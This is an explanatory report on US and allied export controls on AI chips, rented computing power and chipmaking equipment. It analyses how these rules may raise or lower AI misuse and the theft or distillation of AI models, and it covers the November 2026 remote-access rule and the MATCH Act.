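# Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools: their effects on AI misuse and model theft

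## Chips, models and the two harms in question

An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States and some of its allies have applied these controls to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly to keep both out of China. In November 2026 the United States extended the chip rules to computing power that customers rent from foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules.

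Export controls may affect two kinds of harm: the misuse of AI systems, for instance in cyberattacks, and the theft or copying of AI models. Working out whether they increase or reduce each one takes some knowledge of what the chips are for.

### Training a model and running it

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. "Compute" means the computing power available for training or running models.

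An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units. In training, the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text and other data, compares its output with the right answer, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

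Developers need many chips at once because training a large model on only a few would take decades. RAND's 2024 report on the security of model weights cites an estimate of thousands of chip-years for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, according to Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. If all chips are treated as equal, one thousand chip-years of work, a low figure, would take about three weeks on that many chips and 31 years on 32. Developers also can't easily spread the work across many locations, because the chips have to exchange their corrections constantly. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into chips, training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be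 feasible.

Inference means running the finished model. A user sends a question, and the chips use the model's weights to produce an answer. The weights no longer change, so running one copy takes little more than enough chips to hold them in memory. Kimi K3, launched by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Hyperstack, a firm that rents out chips, downloaded them and measured 1,561 gigabytes. Spheron, another chip rental firm, says the model fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total, but is slightly too large for eight of the older B200s, which have 1,536. Thirty-two H100s are also enough. In mid-November 2026, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for the eight-chip B300 server. Both firms have a commercial interest, but their figures for the model's size agree.

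But one copy can serve only so many people, so a popular product needs many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and had around a billion users. Inference took roughly half of its compute that year, and research and training took the rest. Inference also now uses more compute per question, because many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves their answers on hard problems.

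A developer can keep its model's weights secret and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model without the developer's supervision, and the developer cannot recall it.

Some steps in making AI chips depend on very few suppliers. A chipmaker starts with a disc of silicon and uses a lithography machine to print the circuit pattern on it with light, layer by layer, while other machines etch, coat and inspect each layer. It then cuts the disc into chips, which are packaged alongside stacks of very fast memory. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The shortest in use, extreme ultraviolet, does not pass through air or glass, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely precise mirrors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines,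 according to an explainer on Chinese AI from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers. The explainer lists the machines and the fast memory as the two things China struggles to get. A chipmaker that ASML is not allowed to supply cannot buy the same machine elsewhere, which is a large part of why governments can hope to control this trade.

### Misuse, and who commits it

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. That leaves out accidents, and also cases in which a system does damage that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues sort misuse by the type of harm:

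- crime that relies on generated content, such as scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images
- manipulation of what people believe
- cyberattacks
- help with biological and chemical weapons

Their list has no heading for mass surveillance, which belongs here because the controls aim largely at a state and its agencies.

The evidence is uneven across these types. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review that draws on incident records up to August 2026, describes rapid growth in misuse and calls the evidence strong for cyberattacks and fraud. But Bengio and colleagues note that for scams and similar crime, there are many good examples and little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Concern about biological weapons rests more on tests than on events. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that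 the models would help novices build such weapons.

Chip rules also affect some actors much more than others. A criminal does not need to own chips, because he can subscribe to someone else's model, or download an open one and rent a server by the hour. A small group planning one attack may need only a few good answers. A company usually wants customers, so it mainly needs to produce a large volume of answers. It is relevant here when it copies a rival's model or sells tools for surveillance or attack. A state agency can afford nearly all of these options and may be able to use chips owned by its country's companies.

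For break-ins, RAND drew up a finer scale, which grades attacks on model weights by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also applies the scale to the theft of research methods.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person, several days | $1,000 | hobbyists |
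| OC2 | one professional, several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten professionals, several months | $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | the most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

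Employees sit in the middle class although they have far less money than a criminal syndicate, because they already have access.

### Three things that people call model theft

Weight theft is the copying of a developer's secret weights without permission. According to RAND, to use the finished model the thief then needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which he may be able to work out from the weights. Because the file is large, the defender has some chance of noticing the transfer. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

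Theft of trade secrets involves the methods a developer uses to build its models. A method may be thousands of lines of code or a single idea, and the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model he trained afterwards. Training a model also takes compute, data and skilled engineers, and a thief without them would gain little from a stolen method, except perhaps by selling it to somebody better equipped.

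Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using the teacher's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes unauthorised when a company collects a rival's outputs against the rival's terms. This requires no break-in, and companies typically do it by putting very large numbers of questions to the rival's model through ordinary accounts. RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways of attacking weights, which is defensible if imitation counts as theft, but the company ends up with a different set of weights and usually an imperfect imitation.

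These kinds of model theft require different amounts of compute. Someone who steals a model's weights needs chips only to run it, while someone who steals a training method must first do a full training run. Distillation falls in between, because the copyist must train a student model but can get much of the way to the original's performance with a fraction of the usual compute. A chip shortage will therefore affect the three to different degrees, and may discourage some while encouraging others.

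### From a rule to an attack

An export control does not act on attackers directly. If it affects misuse or theft, it does so through a chain of causes:

1. The rule changes who can get chips, or time on chips.
2. That changes who can train or run which models.
3. That changes what attackers can do, and what they gain by stealing.

Any of these links can fail. Chips may reach the buyer through diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. The buyer may also use chips in someone else's data centre, known as remote access, or pool a larger number of weaker chips that the rule permits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls work only if officials can detect all of these workarounds, and that the controls themselves do not give officials the means to do so.

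Having fewer chips may also not lead to weaker models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but that the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Better methods explain some of that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same performance takes an eighth of the compute after two years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the usual reply that better methods also help developers with more compute, who are therefore very likely to stay ahead. That seems right about which developers will lead, but it is less reassuring about misuse, where the worry is often whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, even if a better one exists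 elsewhere.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating how developers run models, argues that training compute no longer determines what a leading model can do, because the same weights can do more with repeated attempts and longer reasoning at inference. Developers can use this to get around a limit on training, but not a limit on chips, since the extra reasoning also needs chips.

The last link, from models to attackers, can depend on how many chips the intended use needs. A company in a country under export controls might obtain a rival's secret weights, for a model about the size of Kimi K3. It could run the model on one rented server, and its engineers could start using it the same day, including to break into computer systems if some of them do that professionally. Having the weights would spare the company the training run, but it would not have enough chips to sell the model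 to ten million subscribers.

Moonshot ran into the second half of this problem with its own model, Kimi K3. Within days of the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) quotes the company's statement, "Our GPUs are feeling it," and connects the general shortage at Chinese developers to American export controls. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told AP (2026) that Moonshot did lack the chips for the surge in demand, but that the main reason was more likely its failure to foresee how popular the model would be, which weakens the case as evidence for that connection.

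Scarce compute might discourage the theft of model weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which training compute levels off while the compute spent on running models grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use the stolen model as widely as its owner does would then face running costs far above the training costs he had saved. Stealing the weights would be worth no more than before, even though the models had become more capable. The argument depends heavily on the thief wanting to use the model that widely. A spy agency with a short list of targets could use it on a much smaller scale and would need far less compute.

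A shortage of chips might also encourage theft. A developer that cannot assemble tens of thousands of chips cannot train a leading model in any useful time, but it could skip training by stealing the weights of one. The same export control can also leave it short of chips for inference, which makes stolen weights less useful. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how severe the shortage is and on what the thief wants the model for.

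A chip shortage could also increase misuse without any theft. A developer with too few chips to serve its own customers can publish its model's weights and let others run the model on their own chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes Moonshot's plan to release Kimi K3 this way, as a means of turning other companies' computing power to its advantage. Once the weights are public, criminals can also run the model on rented servers.

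## How the rules on chips and rented computing power work

An exporter of AI chips has to work out for itself whether a sale needs a licence, and must apply to BIS if it does. The decision comes down to five questions:

1. Is the item on the control list? BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, gives each type of controlled item a number. AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090.
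2. Where is it going? Deliveries to China need a licence, and so do deliveries to many other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Deliveries to close US allies generally do not.
3. Who owns the buyer? Wherever the chips are going, the seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Lawyers call such a buyer a covered company. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.
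4. What will the buyer do with it? Some uses need a licence whatever the destination. Since November 2026 they have included renting large amounts of compute to covered companies.
5. How will BIS review the application? Under a "presumption of denial" BIS will normally refuse. Under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits.

Suppose a firm in Norway orders a thousand H100s for a data centre in Oslo. The H100 is on the export control list, but Norway is a close ally, so the seller can normally ship without a licence. If the firm has a Chinese parent, the seller needs a licence and will probably not get it. If the firm is Norwegian-owned but plans to rent all the chips to a Chinese customer, the seller needs a licence because of how the chips will be used.

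The rules also cover reexports, which move a chip from one foreign country to another, and transfers, which change a chip's use or user within a foreign country.

### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, gives the formula in words. As an equation, it is:

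TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because BIS counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually handle twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score just by quoting a different format.

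BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could stay under the TPP limit by selling small, efficient chips for customers to combine in large numbers. Since October 2023 a data-centre chip has been on the list if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
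- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

The most tightly controlled part of the list, 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The November 2026 rule did not change these technical limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

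The H100 does up to 1,979 trillion ordinary 8-bit operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the highest limit. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS set these limits. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a chip of the same area, so its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9. Both fall just short of the next test, so the H20 was not on the list.

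But TPP measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it reads its memory slightly faster, and inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. A buyer who wanted to run models rather than train them would have lost a much smaller share of performance than the reduction in TPP.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS controls their export through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export controls to a foreign-made AI chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also applies them if the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is a product of American technology or software. Nearly every factory that can make advanced chips uses some American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all such chips.

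The controls still apply to a chip after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a circuit board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. US law ordinarily exempts foreign products whose American parts make up only a small share of their value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that a foreign seller cannot use this exemption if it knows the chips are going to a use the new rule restricts.

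BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List even if the company has no staff or property in the United States. Being listed largely cuts a company off from American goods, which is a serious threat to a data centre that depends on Nvidia.

### Four years of changes

BIS published the first of these rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in October 2022. That rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its best chips with slower connections. A year later, BIS tightened the controls in a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density. The ownership test took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend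 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have bought unlimited chips. Embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Each country in between would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, with some further exceptions. The rule also put the unpublished weights of the most advanced models under export control. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

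Policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The H20 was not on the list, but BIS can require a licence for an unlisted chip by notifying the company directly. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

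In January 2026 BIS went much further. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and must also read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, so BIS was no longer looking only at arithmetic. The main conditions are:

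- An independent American laboratory tests the chips before they leave the United States.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of the number shipped to American customers.
- The sales do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

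Applicants must also name any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. It kept the presumption of denial for faster chips, for shipments that start outside the United States, and for deliveries to covered companies in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Shanghai than to its own data centre in Singapore.

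By then it was unclear whether that last group of buyers still needed licences. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the ownership test for the fastest chips to a different part of the rulebook, and when BIS declined to enforce the rule, some exporters wondered whether the test had lapsed. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying the test still applied. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS also allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences before the guidance, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

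### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

The guidance concerned purchases, but a Chinese company could also rent time on chips in another country. According to the National Law Review commentary, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as American controls tightened. Some of the chips went into data centres that served Chinese customers. Others were probably smuggled into China.

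BIS addressed the renting of computing power in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Under an executive order, recent US rules use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", but the new name does not limit the rule to some future, more powerful kind of system.

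The rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to covered companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758. National Law Review makes the same calculation for other chips:

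| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. The threshold is also low for training, since a run of 1,000 chip-years, which is itself low for a leading model, would take about 16 months on 757 H100s.

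The threshold is much less restrictive for inference. A server with eight B300s can hold the open-weight model Kimi K3 and has a TPP of 432,000, so a data centre could rent 27 of these servers to Chinese customers and remain below the threshold. Computing power is also counted separately for each data centre or linked group, so a company that rented smaller amounts from several unrelated operators would apparently not trigger the threshold. It could run separate copies of a finished model this way, though the approach would hardly work for a training run.

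BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the count just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Linked sites share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system, and a network connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest.

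The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a data centre's customer may be from an unrestricted country but train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. Compute rented to that customer can count towards the threshold. The wording seems broad enough to include a foreign AI developer that rents chips abroad and sells Chinese companies access to its model, though BIS may interpret it more narrowly.

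### Customer checks, deadlines and exemptions

Much depends on what the seller knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Under section 744.24, a chip seller is expected to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

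The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre lawfully installs chips and a year later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the rental as a transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Sellers who ship without a licence must in many cases warn the recipient of this requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

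Data centres that were already providing this much compute to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews all these applications case by case and has not said in advance that it will refuse them.

Recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the customer uses the compute exclusively to rank, filter or suggest existing products or content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The same chips can do either job, so the exemption works only if the data centre can tell what its customer is running.

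The new section does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip installed there has never been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting it.

To counter smuggling, BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need a licence for their data centres in these countries, but their suppliers must report the parties, products, quantities and TPP to BIS each month. The government can add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against any that tolerate evasion.

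The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

### What BIS says the rule is for

BIS says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls. In the rule itself, BIS adds that access to so much compute could help foreign actors train and run models for military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, "coordinated cyber-espionage", "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

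The sentence that names these dangers lists possible uses of rented chips and is not evidence that anyone has used them for espionage or theft. "Algorithmic theft" could mean stealing a developer's training methods, copying its weights, or perhaps distillation. In each case, BIS worries that compute makes the thief more capable. A separate concern is that a shortage of chips may give a company more reason to steal.

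The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is a serious obstacle for a Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model on rented chips. But an intelligence service could stay far below it while running a finished model against a few targets.

### Can BIS regulate a service, and was renting already illegal?

Export law traditionally covers the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled item to the user.

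BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and considers it unclear whether the existing one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, supports every part of the rule.

BIS has a stronger case when a company sells chips to a data centre and knows who will use them, because the agency is then restricting a shipment of goods based on its intended use, as export controls have long done. Its case is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and the operator signs up a new customer. No goods are shipped, so BIS has to argue that the change of use counts as a transfer. That argument has some basis, since BIS regulations define a transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. WilmerHale also notes that, for data centres that were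 already serving covered companies, BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift.

Since 2023, the ownership test has covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS now maintains that this phrase always included chips exported on such a company's behalf, for instance when the company was going to use more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose it voluntarily. As BIS describes it, the 50% test has no minimum number of chips, so it could apply to a small data centre well below the new threshold.

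Morrison Foerster call BIS's account of the earlier law contestable, and Wiley Rein say the controls did not bar such rentals before November. Law firms that advise chip sellers and data centres have an interest in a narrow reading. But BIS's own opinions and its support for the bill are evidence for that reading. BIS's reading of the three words is possible, but a company that rented out chips in 2024 had good reason to think it was acting legally.

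BIS is taking comments on the rule until mid-January 2027. Greenberg Traurig give the deadline as 18 January and Morrison Foerster as 19 January, probably because the 18th is a public holiday. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, writing on 3 December 2026, mention neither an amendment nor a lawsuit. Suing would be harder than usual because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from much of the law American courts ordinarily use to review agency decisions.

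## Controls on chipmaking tools, and spying on chipmakers

A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips can still use Chinese ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict the chipmaking machines that Chinese factories can buy, to limit how many of these chips they can make. The United States also restricts the fast memory used in AI chips, and the work that foreign factories do for Chinese chip designers.

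### Lithography and repeated exposure

Lithography largely determines how fine a chip's circuits can be. For closely packed lines, the narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and cannot go below 0.25.

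The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their resolution limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard version has a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. In practice, the lines factories print with both types are slightly coarser than these limits.

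ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure, and Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead.

A chipmaker can get finer patterns out of a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times. The chipmaker prints every second line, etches those lines into the silicon, and then prints the missing ones in the gaps. TSMC used this kind of technique to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, before it had EUV in production. (The "7" is a trade name for a generation of chips and doesn't measure any part of them.) The Chinese chipmaker SMIC now uses ASML's immersion DUV machines on its 7-nanometre production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. IO+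 reports that Huawei's Ascend chips depend on repeated exposure.

This takes more time and wastes more chips. Each extra pass occupies an expensive machine, adds etching and coating steps, and has to line up with earlier passes to within a few nanometres. If a chip needed 30 extra passes and each one ruined 1% of the remaining chips, the factory would lose 26% of its output. A government that badly wants AI chips may be willing to pay for that.

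Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes a stronger claim for the controls in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He says China can't make its own chips without foreign tools and probably won't be able to for years. That may be true of a factory that has no such tools, but many Chinese factories already have them.

Estimates of how many DUV machines China has vary widely, partly because people count different things. According to IO+, more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. In 2023 the Chinese press quoted Shen Bo, who runs ASML's business in China, as saying that the country would soon have close to 1,400 machines, but he was counting all of ASML's lithography and measuring machines, including old models that cannot make advanced chips.

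Figures for China's share of ASML's sales differ for a similar reason. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives 29.1% for 2025, while *ASML Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, gives 33%. Both figures are probably right, because ASML's quarterly results break down only machine sales by country, while its annual accounts also include servicing. ASML reported about €24.5 billion from machines in 2025 and €32.7 billion in total. On those totals, China bought about €8.1 billion of machines and paid roughly €1.4 billion for servicing. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

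### Memory, and chips made by foreign factories

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory packaged beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted its sale to China, and covered the Korean companies through the foreign direct product rule. The restriction applies to memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, a limit low enough to include every kind then in production.

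The restriction does not apply to memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with its memory in China until April 2025, while Huawei could not legally buy the same memory for its own chips.

A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a foreign factory, called a foundry, to make it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC, which had apparently produced it for another Chinese company. Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that requires foundries to presume that any processor they make with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip. Foundries also had to check and report on some of their customers, according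 to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

There were three ways to overcome the presumption, two of which the law firm ArentFox Schiff sets out in detail:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its criteria for an "authorised" designer, certifies that the chip's speed and density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
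- A packaging company approved by BIS makes a similar certification.

The transistor count is a crude test, but a foundry can estimate it from the chip it is making, without relying on the designer's claims about its speed. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

In November 2026 BIS closed the second and third routes to many designers. According to National Law Review, the change affects any designer that is based, or whose parent company is based, in China, in a long list of other countries of concern, or in one of the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised. Holland & Knight point out that companies headquartered outside Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries cannot be authorised, which shuts out Israeli designers unless BIS has already approved them.

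TSMC reacted within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC would stop some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Most Chinese designers would have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes instead, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

The change also affects chips that have little to do with AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes delays for makers of phone, television and car chips, some of them outside China. The presumption about 16-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, although the article presents it as new. Until November, a designer of phone chips could usually overcome it with a transistor count.

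### The allies' controls and the MATCH Act

American toolmakers have needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that make advanced chips since October 2022. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines that September, and for two older models a year later.

The allies' rules on maintenance are looser than the American ones. Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, but the American firms KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Without regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, these machines gradually lose performance.

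A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would force the allies to choose between adopting American rules and having the United States impose them. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), in April. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill's two main provisions after an early amendment would ban the sale of immersion machines to anyone in China and largely cut off five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) from equipment, spare parts and servicing.

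Allied governments would have 150 days to match these controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to Dutch and Japanese machines. It could do so because the machines contain American parts, or chips made with American technology. BIS controls TSMC's exports on much the same grounds.

Later drafts were softer on some points. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Baumgartner's June proposal to amend the annual defence bill, gave the allies 240 days and allowed one extension of up to 60. It required a licence for servicing instead of banning it. It exempted existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, and it would have expired after five years. The Senate version kept the 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90.

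By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing people familiar with private negotiations, reported that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the 2027 defence bill. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, so it was not clear which deadline the bill kept. The ban on servicing had been replaced by a requirement that companies like ASML get American permission to service restricted machines. The bill's chances are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

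ChinaTalk stresses that once the controls are in law, no president could relax them alone. If the five-year limit is still in the final text, that protection would be temporary.

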